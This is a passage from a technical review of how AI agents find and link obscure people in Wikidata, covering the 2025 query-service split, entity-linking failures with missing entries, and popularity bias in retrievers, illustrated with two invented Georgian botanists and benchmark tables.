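SPARQL doesn't depend on vectors, but it no longer covers all of Wikidata in one place. On 9 May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikidata and Wikipedia, split the query service in two. According to Wikidata's *WDQS graph split* page, the service had become too large for its database software, Blazegraph. Rebuilding the service from a full copy of Wikidata took one to two months and sometimes crashed. Guillaume, writing for the Foundation on a Wikimedia mailing list, said that removing scholarly articles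 was the only known split that would shrink the graph enough.

*The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph* (Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, 2025) gives the rules for dividing items between the main and scholarly services. An item goes to the scholarly service if editors have given it a type of scholarly publication, or if its type is on a list of 49 that includes scholarly articles, theses and corrections. The list also includes "Bachelor of Literature", which is a degree. About 77 million items stayed in the main service. The items that moved are over a third of the total but hold more than half of the recorded facts, 8.7 billion against 8.4 billion in the main service.

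The separation keeps each fact with the item it belongs to. Authorship is a statement on the paper's item, so it moved with the paper, while the author's own item stayed in the main service. A query to the main service for papers by a particular botanist will usually return no rows and no error message, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the botanist published nothing.

Users could still query the whole graph on an older server until the Foundation switched it off on 20 January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)*. Combining people and papers on the official service now requires a federated query, which sends part of the question to the other service. Hanski, Crum and Taelman (2025) point out that whoever writes the query must change it by hand and know which service holds which data. None of the six tools is specific to the scholarly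 service, so the agent has to know about the split and write the federated query itself.

Language models often make mistakes with this. Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic SPARQL*, asked a small open-weight model from OpenAI for a query listing Tim Berners-Lee's publications that appear in both DBLP, a computer science database, and Wikidata. The model got an endpoint address and the structure of the data wrong. It also sent the Wikidata part to the main service, so the query would have missed most papers even with these errors fixed. This was a single example from a model without tools, and stronger models with access to documentation should do better.

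The official scholarly service may have hardly any users. In *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, Bluerasberry (2026) reported that usage had fallen to perhaps nothing between November 2025 and January 2026, and knew of no project that relied on the service. Bluerasberry discloses being a developer of Scholia, a site that builds profiles of researchers from Wikidata, and is also the Rasberry who co-wrote the paper with Lubiana, so the two accounts are not independent. Scholia's team rewrote about 400 queries and moved to a complete copy of Wikidata at the University of Freiburg. The copy runs on QLever, the engine Kronk also used.

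The Foundation plans to replace Blazegraph by summer 2027. Its proposal, *New Database Backend for WDQS*, recommends QLever, which loaded all of Wikidata in tests. The proposal also acknowledges that the split did not solve the underlying problem. QLever would make it possible to reunite the two parts, but Bluerasberry suspects that the Foundation and Wikimedia Deutschland are reluctant to include citation data at all.

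### Two botanists compared

Two invented people, Lomidze and Kapanadze, show how these limits combine. Lomidze has a Georgian Wikipedia article and a Wikidata entry with English text and 30 statements. Kapanadze has no article, and the Wikidata entry has four statements (human, botanist, a date of birth and an employer).

A user who doesn't know either name might ask for Georgian botanists of the 1930s. Vector search can find Lomidze because the item's text is close in meaning to the question. Kapanadze has no vector, and keyword search matches only names and descriptions, so it can find the entry only if a description contains a word such as "botanist". Some people in Kronk's data had no English description, and this is probably more common among people without an article.

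If the user gives the name, whether the agent finds Kapanadze depends on the entry's label. An entry with an English label should appear in the keyword results, though it could still be dropped when the results are merged. If the only label is in Georgian script, the agent would have to search for that spelling, but the documentation doesn't specify whether keyword search then uses the original query or its English translation.

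The difference disappears once the agent has Kapanadze's identifier, because statement lookup works on any item and returns the employer for both Kapanadze and Lomidze. The agent might get the identifier from a library catalogue or another website that links to Wikidata.

An agent can also use SPARQL to search without a name or a vector. It can ask for every botanist whose employer is in Tbilisi, and Kapanadze will match if the employer's entry states its location. But this works only if the agent thinks to write such a query, finds the right Wikidata identifiers for "botanist" and "employer", and asks for enough rows. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) describes such searches as fragile when a question identifies its answer through several unnamed steps.

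The main query service doesn't include either botanist's papers. This matters more for Kapanadze, because a paper may be the only other public evidence of where Kapanadze worked, while Lomidze's workplace may well be mentioned in Lomidze's Wikipedia article.

### Does recording each fact once offset popularity?

Wikimedia argues that its tools can help correct language models' bias towards information that appears many times in their training data. Wikidata records each statement once and describes this as "a more balanced representation regardless of popularity". Wikimedia Deutschland presented the database at its launch as more equitable because a diverse group of volunteers can add topics that other sources neglect.

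The argument holds for statement lookup and SPARQL. Kapanadze's employer takes up one row, just as a Nobel laureate's does, and a query for botanists returns both people regardless of fame. Wikidata can therefore help most where model memory is weakest, if it has an entry with the needed fact.

The argument is much weaker for item search, where the developers want agents to begin. An item needs a Wikipedia article to get a vector, and whether someone has an article depends partly on how much attention they have received. Wikidata's own inclusion rules are looser, so the Wikipedia requirement makes popularity a factor again at the first step.

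Among the items that have vectors, each fact appears once, but an item with many statements gets several chunks, and each chunk gives it another chance to match a query. An item with text in several languages can also appear in several ranked lists, which raises its score under reciprocal rank fusion. These advantages favour well-documented people, though they may be small, and a long entry often deserves to rank higher because it answers more questions.

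Wikimedia Deutschland has not published a comparison of how well the search works for famous and obscure items. Saadé told Stack Overflow that the team could use test questions to compare two versions of the database but found it harder to judge whether the final version was good, so it was asking users for feedback. The claim about balance is therefore a reasonable expectation about Wikidata's structure, but nobody has tested it on the search tool.

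Storage alone would not prevent the project from including people like Kapanadze. The 44 million published rows take up about 123 gigabytes. Adding one English vector for each of the 47 to 54 million excluded items that are not scholarly publications would roughly double that, since a thin entry needs only one chunk. Computing the vectors and searching them quickly would take more resources, and the project depends on partner companies for both. Saadé also sees a benefit in including poorly maintained items, because editors could then find them and fill in what is missing.

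## Matching names to entries when the entity is obscure or absent

A search tool only returns entries that might match a name. An agent can read the results of Wikidata's item search and decide which entry is right, or that none fits, or it can leave that decision to an entity linker. Both methods are more likely to fail when the person is obscure, and a wrong choice is harder to notice than an empty result.

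### How a linker decides

A linker works from a mention, the words that name an entity, and its context, the text around them. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (Farhan, 2024) shows why both matter with the sentence "To save Troy from destruction, Paris had to be sacrificed." The word "Paris" alone would lead to the French capital, while the rest of the sentence points to the character from the *Iliad*. But the context alone doesn't show whether the linker should identify Paris or Troy.

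Researchers usually mark the mentions in advance and test only the linking. The linker lists candidate entries, often with a bi-encoder, a dense retriever that uses one neural network to encode the mention and its context and another to encode the entries' descriptions. A cross-encoder, which is slower but more accurate, can then read the mention together with each candidate and score the match.

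Careful scoring doesn't help if the right entry is not a candidate, and developers sometimes exclude obscure entries on purpose. *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (2025) describes a question-answering system whose keyword index leaves out every Wikidata entity with fewer than ten predicates (kinds of recorded fact), reducing more than 80 million entities to 15 million. Kapanadze, with four statements, would be left out.

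Finally, the linker either chooses a candidate or returns NIL. The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) lists four ways to produce NIL. The linker can return it when it finds no candidates or when the best score falls below a threshold. Its developers can also add NIL to the list of candidates, or train a separate classifier to accept or reject the best match. In *Learn to Not Link* (2023), Zhu, Yu and colleagues used a threshold. Their linker scored each candidate from 0 to 1 and returned NIL if none reached 0.5.

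### How a famous namesake wins

Suppose a text mentions Nino Kapanadze's work at a herbarium, and Wikidata has entries for both the botanist and a footballer of the same name. A simple linker could compare the candidates with the formula

P(entry | name, context) ∝ P(entry | name) × P(context | entry).

The first factor on the right is how often the name refers to that entry, which developers can estimate from links in Wikipedia. The second is how likely the surrounding words are if the text is about that entry.

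Suppose 95 of every 100 links on this name lead to the footballer and 5 to the botanist, and a mention of a herbarium is ten times as likely in a sentence about the botanist as in one about the footballer. The odds still favour the footballer by 95/5 × 1/10 = 1.9 to 1, so the linker picks the footballer. It would pick the botanist only if the context favoured the botanist by more than 19 to 1.

Neural linkers don't calculate this product explicitly, but they can learn a similar preference from training text that mentions famous people often and obscure ones hardly at all. For example, Wikipedia lists more than 30 entities called Naumann. Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) report in *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* that each appears at most three times in a typical training set. The preference is often correct, since most people who type a famous name mean its famous bearer,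 but it is wrong for those who mean someone else.

If Wikidata has no entry for the botanist, the footballer may be the only candidate. The candidates' probabilities must add up to 1, so he then gets a probability of 1, even if the text mentions a herbarium. A linker that can't answer NIL, meaning that no entry matches, will therefore choose the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues give a real example from a 1996 news report by a journalist called Peter Blackburn. The candidates were a bishop, a politician and a badminton player, none of them the journalist, so the right answer was NIL.

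### AmbER sets

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, measured the preference for famous entities with AmbER ("ambiguous entity retrieval") sets. Each set contains Wikidata entities that share a name, and queries about them. The "head" is the entity with the most Wikipedia page views in October 2019, and the others are the "tail". One set includes President Abraham Lincoln and a trombonist called Abe Lincoln. Each query is about a fact that only one member of the set has, so "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" can only refer to the trombonist.

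The dataset has 2,093 sets of people who share a name and 5,237 such sets of other things, such as films and companies. Its roughly 80,000 queries cover three tasks: answering a question, checking a claim, and filling in a missing value such as a company's country. Four systems had to find the right Wikipedia article for each query. TF-IDF matches words, DPR is a dense retriever, and BLINK and Bootleg are based on entity linkers. For the question about the trombonist, BLINK ranked the president first, Nebraska fourth and the trombonist sixth.

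The table shows how often, on questions about people, a system ranked a namesake's article above the right one.

| System | Questions about the best-known bearer | Questions about a lesser-known bearer |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 3.7% | 28.7% |

Chen and colleagues say the systems were about twice as likely to return wrong documents for the less popular bearer of a name. This is a cautious summary, since every system confused the less popular bearer with a namesake more than twice as often as the more popular one on every task, and usually more than three times as often.

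The questions contained enough information to choose the right article. In a small study, seven people read about 120 of them and chose from three articles each time. They made no mistakes on the questions about people, while the best system, Bootleg, was right 79.6% of the time. Given the right article, a question-answering model did slightly better on lesser-known people than on famous ones. When it relied on BLINK's search results, its score fell to 33.8 for famous people and 22.3 for lesser-known ones, so most of the errors came from the search.

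Newer systems have since replaced all four. The sets also left out the hardest cases, because every entity in them had a Wikipedia article.

### Why tests leave out missing entities

Zhu and colleagues looked at three other popular benchmarks and found that two, MSNBC and WNED-WIKI, contained no NIL cases, meaning names with no matching entry. One reason is convenience, since links inside Wikipedia provide millions of ready-made examples of names matched to entries, but none for entities that have no article.

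Labelling NIL cases by hand is slow and unreliable, because someone has to establish that no entry fits. Zhu and colleagues checked 300 NIL labels in AIDA, a benchmark of Reuters news stories, and found that about 10% were wrong, including one for "EU", which has an obvious entry. Correct labels also go out of date as editors add entries. In *It's All About the Confidence*, Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) examined 100 apparent errors by their own linker and found that 18 were not errors, mainly because the benchmark gave NIL for names that now have entries.

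Entity-linking evaluations commonly score only the mentions whose entity is in the knowledge base, even if the data contain others. A linker therefore loses no points for never returning NIL (no matching entry).

Testing an entity linker only on names that have an entry can hide many of its errors. Zhu and colleagues found that BLINK with its cross-encoder scored 87.5% on AIDA when NIL cases (names with no entry) were excluded and 79.6% when they were included. It recognised only 45% of the NIL cases. Its accuracy on names with an entry also fell, to 83.1%, probably because the option to answer NIL led it to reject some correct matches.

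The drop would be larger in a text about obscure people. If a share n of the names have no entry, a linker that never returns NIL can link at most 1 − n of them correctly. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark in which a third of the cases are NIL, but 83% of these are ordinary phrases, such as "the householder", that match the title of a film or novel. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about people who have no entry.

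### Rare names in old music magazines

Graciotti and colleagues provide a better test with MHERCL, a benchmark of 2,370 mentions in English music magazines from 1823 to 1900. Annotators found no Wikidata entry for 30% of them, which are called NIL cases. The researchers also used the English part of HIPE-2020, a smaller benchmark of historical newspapers with 40% NIL cases. They scored linkers by F1, which combines precision and recall, and included a baseline that always answered NIL.

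| System | F1 on MHERCL | F1 on HIPE-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers NIL | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| ReLiK, a specialised linker | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| BLINK | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| C-BLINK with a NIL rule | 0.74 | 0.67 |

On HIPE-2020, the dummy beat seven of the eight existing specialised linkers. The eighth, ReFinED, can answer NIL and scored only slightly higher than the dummy. The texts are old and also contain scanning errors and outdated names, so missing entries were not the linkers' only difficulty.

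C-BLINK extends BLINK by removing candidates of the wrong type and those whose dates are too late for the text. BLINK linked Fabio Constantini, a musician of the 1630s mentioned in an 1824 magazine, to Claudio Constantini, who was born in 1983. The filters rule out such matches but raised F1 on MHERCL by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Most of the gain came from a rule for answering NIL. C-BLINK compares the best candidate's score s with the average score m of all candidates, and answers NIL if

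(s − m) / ((s + m) / 2) < τ,

where τ is a small threshold. The idea is that a correct match should stand out from the rest. This raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.74. The researchers tried many rules and thresholds, so the best result could be partly luck. However, a classifier that they trained on HIPE-2020 and then tested on MHERCL also reached 0.74, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The rule can produce NIL answers for entities that do have an entry. Such answers made up about 69% of C-BLINK's remaining errors on MHERCL, and in more than half of these cases the right entry was on the candidate list. An agent that treats NIL as proof that a person is not in Wikidata would often be wrong.

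Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues (2025) compared ReLiK with general-purpose language models on a slightly larger version of MHERCL in *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents*. Each system had to find and link the names in 928 sentences, and the language models linked each name by giving the title of a Wikipedia article. The researchers left out NIL cases.

| Measure | ReLiK | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
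|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.7% | 60.3% | 58.8% | 40.1% |
| Precision | 72.8% | 47.3% | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| F1 | 56.1% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 37.3% |

The two larger language models found more of the entities but made more false links. Among entities with at most 20 Wikidata statements, ReLiK found about 15% and none of the language models reached 30%. GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama model linked Genoa's little-known Teatro Sant'Agostino to the more famous Teatro Carlo Felice. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

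ReLiK's F1 is 56.1% here, against the 31% that Graciotti and colleagues report on nearly the same texts, but most of the difference may arise because the higher figure leaves out names that have no entry (NIL cases). If ReLiK links 45.7% of the names that have an entry, and 30% of all names have none, it gets 0.457 × 0.70, or about 32%, of all names right, which is close to the lower figure.

### Letting a language model choose

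Language models are bad at producing Wikidata identifiers from memory. Boscariol and colleagues abandoned this approach after GPT-3.5 scored below 1% precision. *LLMAEL* (Xin, Qi and colleagues, 2024) also found that models invent identifiers, and instead used a language model to write extra context about each mention for a conventional linker. After further training on such text, the linker's average accuracy on six standard benchmarks rose from 85.5% to 86.7%.

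Recent systems make better use of language models by having them choose from a list of real entries. Santini and colleagues used a multilingual bi-encoder to find candidates, then asked a language model whether any of them matched the mention and, if so, which one. This method reached an F1 of 0.70 on the English part of a later version of MHERCL, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o mini without a candidate list.

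When a single prompt covered both choosing an entry and deciding whether one existed, the models tended to pick one of the candidates. Asking about NIL in a separate prompt raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.72 on English newspapers in HIPE-2020. It lowered the score on scholarly commentaries, where only 2.4% of names had no entry, because the models answered NIL too often. Results also varied by language, and in Swedish newspapers the model recognised only 18% of the names that had no entry.

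*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on nine English datasets. A search tool supplied 16 candidates with short descriptions, and a language model picked one or answered that none fit. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with a trained dense retriever, averaged an F1 of 88.5, compared with 82.3 for the retriever alone.

Three of the datasets separate the effects of fame and shared names. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5.4-mini with different search tools.

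| Search tool | Famous bearer of a shared name | Lesser-known bearer | Rare entity with a distinctive name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own search | 79.6 | 59.7 | 97.2 |
| BM25 | 86.8 | 74.8 | 97.8 |
| Trained dense retriever | 84.8 | 83.8 | 97.8 |

Rare entities were easy to link if their names were distinctive. Entities that shared a name with a better-known one were at almost no disadvantage with the trained retriever, but they still trailed by about 20 points with Wikipedia's search, the kind of public tool an agent is likely to use. Fame also affected the model's final choice. In sports reports, it repeatedly linked "England" to the country even though the national football team was among the candidates.

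The models were much worse at noticing that the right entry was missing from the list. Wikipedia's search left it out in 12.1% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini recognised an average of 29% of these omissions. With BM25, the figures were 9.6% and 45%. When the model failed to notice the omission, it chose a wrong entry. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which a model sometimes gave no answer although the right entry was on its list, typically after reasoning in too much detail.

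Polat and colleagues used only names that have an entry in the knowledge base, so whenever the right entry was missing from the list of candidates, the search had failed to find it. A list without the right person looks the same whether the search missed the entry or nobody has written one. An agent that finds no match should try another spelling or tool before concluding that the person is not in Wikidata.

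The language model chose among candidates by comparing the context with each one's description, which came from Wikipedia for two of the three search tools. Kapanadze has no Wikipedia article, so the model would have very little text to compare. The results for rare entities with distinctive names may therefore overstate how well the method would work for people like Kapanadze.

### After a wrong link

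Suppose the agent chooses a chemist called Nino Kapanadze who also worked in Tbilisi. Statement lookup then returns the chemist's employer, dates and library identifiers, which may all be wrong for the botanist. The agent may follow an identifier to a library catalogue and list the chemist's papers, and each new source will seem to confirm the last. Checking the finished biography against Wikidata won't reveal the mistake if the agent uses the same entry, though it might well catch a fact that the model had made up.

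A type check, like the one in *SAGA*, would catch a scientist's name linked to a football club but not one linked to another scientist. Dates can help, as in C-BLINK, but only if the entry has them and the two people lived at different times.

Wrong links can also make true statements look false. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that extracts facts from a language model and checks them against Wikidata. When the system had identified the right entity, more than 95% of the facts matched. Most validation failures came from mistakes in matching names to entries, sometimes among hundreds of similarly named candidates, rather than from errors by the language model.

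Few studies directly measure wrong links inside agents. The closest is *SAGA*, which analyzes the errors of another agent, SPINACH, that writes Wikidata queries step by step. SPINACH answered 111 questions wrongly across two test sets. In 37 of these cases, its search had returned a wrong entity that no type check could have corrected. These cases made up 2 of 28 errors in one set and 35 of 83 in the other. The analysis doesn't separate famous entities from obscure ones.

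An agent can sometimes recover from a wrong link by reading the entry, noticing that the dates or occupation don't fit, and searching again. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this, how much more often they choose the wrong entry for obscure people, or how many false statements result from each wrong link.

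## Entities that are in the index but that search rarely returns

Search tools often fail to return entries that are in their index, and several studies have found that dense retrievers miss rare entities more often than common ones.

### Simple questions about rare names

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduces EntityQuestions, a test made by turning Wikidata facts into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The test covers 24 kinds of fact, with up to 1,000 questions each. It uses only facts that also appear in a Wikipedia sentence, so the passages being searched should always contain the answer.

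They compared BM25 with a version of DPR trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had asked a search engine. The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
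| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |

DPR, a dense retriever, did well on the entities with the most Wikipedia links but quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25, a keyword search method, was less sensitive to rarity. A rare surname helps keyword search because few passages contain it. A dense retriever compresses a whole passage into one embedding, which, according to the survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), often captures what kind of thing the question is after, such as a place, but not which one.

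Rare names only partly explained DPR's low scores. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace facts, its score on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. The training names shared no words with the test names, so DPR could handle unfamiliar names once it had learned the type of question. But its score on Natural Questions fell to 62.8%, and its average on EntityQuestions rose only to 56.2%.

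Most of the gain came from changing how DPR encoded passages. Training only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, while training only the question encoder gave 45.4%. The repair therefore takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to compute a new embedding for every passage in the index.

Newer dense retrievers do about as well as BM25 on average. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports EntityQuestions scores of 71.2% for BM25, 71.0% for the dense retriever bge-base and 72.4% for e5-base. Adding an embedding for each entity raised bge-base's score to 76.8%. In a version built on an older model, the improvement was largest for rare entities. New entities can be added without retraining, but the method computes each embedding from Wikipedia passages that link to the entity, and Kapanadze would have none.

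### A score for how findable an entity is

EntityQuestions shows which questions a retriever fails on, while *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measures which entities it tends to miss. The researchers drew 7 million random entities from Wikidata, kept those with an English Wikipedia article, and represented each one by the article's first paragraph.

Their Retrieval Probability Score (RPS) works as follows. For a target entity x, the researchers collect the set T of entities that Wikidata links directly to x and that also have English articles. Each related entity t then serves as a query. The retriever compares t's paragraph with those of N candidates, which are x itself and N − 1 random entities that have no direct link to t. Hit(x, t) is 1 if x ranks among the top k candidates and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over all the related entities:

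RPS(x) = (1 / |T|) × sum over all t in T of Hit(x, t),

where |T| is the number of related entities. Suppose a botanist's related entities are a university, a birthplace, a country, a teacher and a field of study. If the botanist reaches the top k only for the university, the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

The researchers used k = 50 and N = 800, so a random ranking would score 50/800, or 6.25%, on average. They chose a large pool because with only 100 candidates, an entity would reach the top 50 half the time by luck. They report that Contriever, a common baseline among dense retrievers, ranked the target in the top 50 about 11% of the time on average, less than twice the rate expected by chance.

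The paper's appendix implies a higher average score for Contriever, 23%. It reports the average error of a method that predicts a score of 0 for every entity, and since no score is below 0, that error must equal the average score. The two averages may describe different samples of entities. The table uses the appendix for all eight retrievers, and its last two columns are calculated from it in a similar way.

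| Retriever | Average score | Entities scoring below 0.33 | Entities scoring 0.66 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.23 | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.25 | 72.6% | 8.0% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.26 | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.28 | 67.7% | 10.8% |
| GritLM-7B | 0.28 | 67.3% | 10.8% |
| Reason-Embed | 0.29 | 65.9% | 10.9% |
| Jina-v3 | 0.34 | 54.8% | 12.4% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.50 | 27.4% | 29.7% |

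ReasonIR-8B, a model trained for questions that require reasoning, did best by a wide margin but still missed half the time. Jina-v3 came second. Its developer, Jina AI, also supplies the embedding model for Wikidata's vector search, but the score may not carry over to that search because Wikidata's embeddings come from lists of statements, not Wikipedia paragraphs.

The scores do not measure how likely an agent is to find an entity. The test is too easy in one respect, because a real index has millions of entries, including many that resemble the target, such as the botanist's colleagues. Taghavi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that dense search loses accuracy faster than keyword search as an index grows. They also cite a proof that embeddings of any fixed length cannot produce every combination of top results.

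The test is too hard in another respect, because the related entities can be anything that Wikidata links to the target, including a person's country. Hardly anyone would look for a botanist by searching with a paragraph about Georgia. The scores are more useful for comparing retrievers, or entities within one retriever.

### Predicting which entities a search will miss

Computing the score takes many searches for each entity. Taghavi and colleagues found that they could estimate it from the entity's embedding alone, before building an index. For each retriever, they trained a small statistical model on entities with measured scores, then tested it on others. Predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78, so the predictions accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation. Low-scoring entities also tended to have embeddings in the same regions, which suggests that the misses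 are systematic.

For the weaker retrievers, the method that sorted entities into low, middle and high scores was only a small improvement over always guessing the largest group. It put 79.5% of Contriever's entities in the right group, but calling every entity "low" would have been right for 75.3%. For ReasonIR-8B, the method was right for 67.4% of entities, while always guessing the largest group would have been right for no more than 43%.

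The researchers built a repair tool, Argus, on these predictions. It works on a collection of documents before anyone searches it:

1. Software finds the names in each document.
2. The prediction model estimates a score for each name and flags those below 0.3.
3. A BM25 search for each flagged name fetches two first paragraphs from Wikipedia.
4. Argus adds new versions of the document to the index and keeps the original. It either makes one copy for each fetched paragraph, with the paragraph appended, or has a language model write a single version with short descriptions after the flagged names.

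They measured the effect with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards a search for putting relevant documents near the top. For the first k results,

DCG@k = sum for i = 1 to k of rel(i) / log₂(i + 1),

where rel(i) is the relevance of the document at rank i. Dividing by the highest DCG@k that any ranking could achieve gives nDCG@k. If only one document is relevant, its nDCG@5 is 1 at rank one, 0.5 at rank three and 0 at rank six or below. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

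Appending paragraphs raised nDCG@5 by 3.4 points and nDCG@10 by 4.5 points on average, across eight retrievers and three benchmarks that test searches requiring reasoning. The version written by a language model gained about 2.2 points, averaged over both measures. Starting scores were low, often between 5 and 20 points, so a few points are a substantial gain. Gains varied widely. On one benchmark, ImpliRet, nDCG@5 rose from 29.1 to 45.2 for NV-Embed-v2 but only from 4.8 to 5.1 for Reason-Embed.

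Rewriting documents can improve retrieval even without adding more copies to the index. On three subjects from the BRIGHT benchmark, BGE-M3's score rose from 10.4 to 13.5 when the rewritten documents replaced the originals.

It is less clear that the predictions are needed. On the same three subjects, adding text for flagged names raised BGE-M3's score to 13.9. Adding it for every name gave 12.6 in one table in the paper and 13.3 in another, and adding it for a random selection of names gave 11.5. But across all of BRIGHT, Argus flagged 95% of the names for this retriever. A random selection of that size would include nearly all the same names, so it should have done almost as well.

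### Who benefits from the repair

Argus needs a reference text that covers the entity. Its reference texts were the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and the botanist Kapanadze has no article. The BM25 search would still return the two closest matches, perhaps including one about the footballer Nino Kapanadze. Appending that paragraph to a document about the botanist could make the document appear in searches for the footballer. The language model version is partly protected against this because it is instructed to leave a name alone if the Wikipedia text describes something else.

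Lomidze has an article only in Georgian and would have the same problem with an English reference text. Neither person could have been in the sample used to measure the scores. A library or archive could use its own biographical notes instead of Wikipedia, but someone would have to write them first.

### Whether low scores follow popularity

Taghavi and colleagues argue that retrievers inherit a "systematic tail problem", but they did not compare their scores with page views, links or any other measure of popularity. Their sample would also make a link with popularity hard to test, because it leaves out every entity without an English article. An entity may score low for reasons other than obscurity, such as a vague first paragraph or related entities that have little to do with it.

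The scores are also an uneven guide to whether a search succeeds. When each document was given the highest predicted score of any name in it, the relevant documents that the search found scored higher than those it missed in 59 of 90 comparisons. This was true in all 18 comparisons for Contriever, but in only 41 of 72 for the other four retrievers.

*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) gives better evidence for a link with familiarity. Developers build dense retrievers from language models that already contain many facts, so the researchers suspected that a retriever given a question partly searches for the answer its language model rates most likely. To test this, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. They measured how much more probability the language model gave the usual answer than the alternative, then checked how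 much higher the retriever scored the sentence containing the usual answer.

The two measures were positively correlated for all eight retrievers, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for one version of Qwen3-Embedding. Some retrievers gave a high score to a sentence containing the expected answer even when the sentence stated a different kind of fact from the one the question asked for. On real questions with several correct answers, all the retrievers tended to favour the answer that the model had learned.

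If a user asks which botanists worked in Tbilisi, a passage about a well-known botanist may outrank one about Kapanadze even if both answer the question equally well. Keyword search can match the rare names in EntityQuestions because they appear in the questions, but here the rare name is the answer, so the user doesn't know to type it.

The experiment used short artificial sentences and only answers that the model's software treats as a single unit, which excludes most unusual surnames. It also included only cases in which the model already favoured the usual answer. The results therefore show that the bias exists but not how often it changes ordinary search results.

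Retrievers also have biases unrelated to fame. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites findings that dense retrievers respond to a passage's length, the position of words in it and whether AI wrote it. Searches can also miss unusual kinds of fact, even about famous people. In *STAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied retrievers that follow chains of relations through a knowledge graph. For one of them, 55.5% of errors on a standard test involved chains from the least common fifth in its training data, compared with 17.9% of its correct results.

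### Training a retriever on rare entities

In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can remove the disadvantage of rare entities. They trained Contriever further to make their own retriever, also called RPDR. They used PopQA and EntityQuestions, and called an entity "long-tail" if its frequency was between 10 and 100 and "frequent" if it was above 10,000. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer.

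| System | PopQA, long-tail | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, long-tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% | 49.3% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% |

On PopQA's long-tail entities, BM25 beat every dense retriever that lacked the extra training, but it did much worse than they did on frequent entities. On EntityQuestions, the newer dense retrievers matched BM25 in the top 10 results and were slightly behind it in the top 20. RPDR beat BM25 on long-tail entities in both tests.

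To train RPDR, the researchers generated questions from Wikidata facts about less popular subjects. They trained a second model to reconstruct text from its embedding and kept only the questions it reconstructed correctly. The idea is that if a subject's name can be recovered from the embedding, the embedding contains enough detail for the retriever to learn from.

Most of the improvement came from the generated questions. A random selection of them raised Contriever's score on long-tail PopQA entities from 52.3% to 66.8%, and the reconstruction test added 7.7 points. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever's top result was a passage about John X of Antioch, while RPDR found the right person.

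RPDR still has trouble with unusual names. The researchers attributed 72% of the 50 failures they examined to names with complex spellings or rare characters. RPDR never trained on such names because the reconstruction test had rejected them. BM25 handles them better, and a small model that chose between BM25 and RPDR for each question raised the PopQA long-tail score to 79.1%. A Georgian surname in Latin letters might cause the same difficulty, though the study did not test this.

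RPDR may do less well on questions that users phrase in their own words than it did in testing. The researchers generated its training questions in much the same way as the test questions, and for EntityQuestions they also used that test's own training set. Sciavolino and colleagues had found that learning a question pattern closes most of the gap for that pattern but not for others.

The measure also counts any passage containing the answer's words as a success, even one about a different person born in Rome when the question is about John XIX. RPDR still did better under a stricter check that accepted only the first paragraph of the right Wikipedia article.

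### Telling a missed entry from an absent one

Few studies count entries that a search missed separately from entries that the index lacks. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence. Search failures, mostly due to information missing from the collection, caused 32.5% of its errors. Another 31.0% occurred when the system found the right evidence but gave a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, a test of simple factual questions, search failures made up 47% of errors. The analysis doesn't include a separate count of search failures in which the information was in the collection but wasn't returned.

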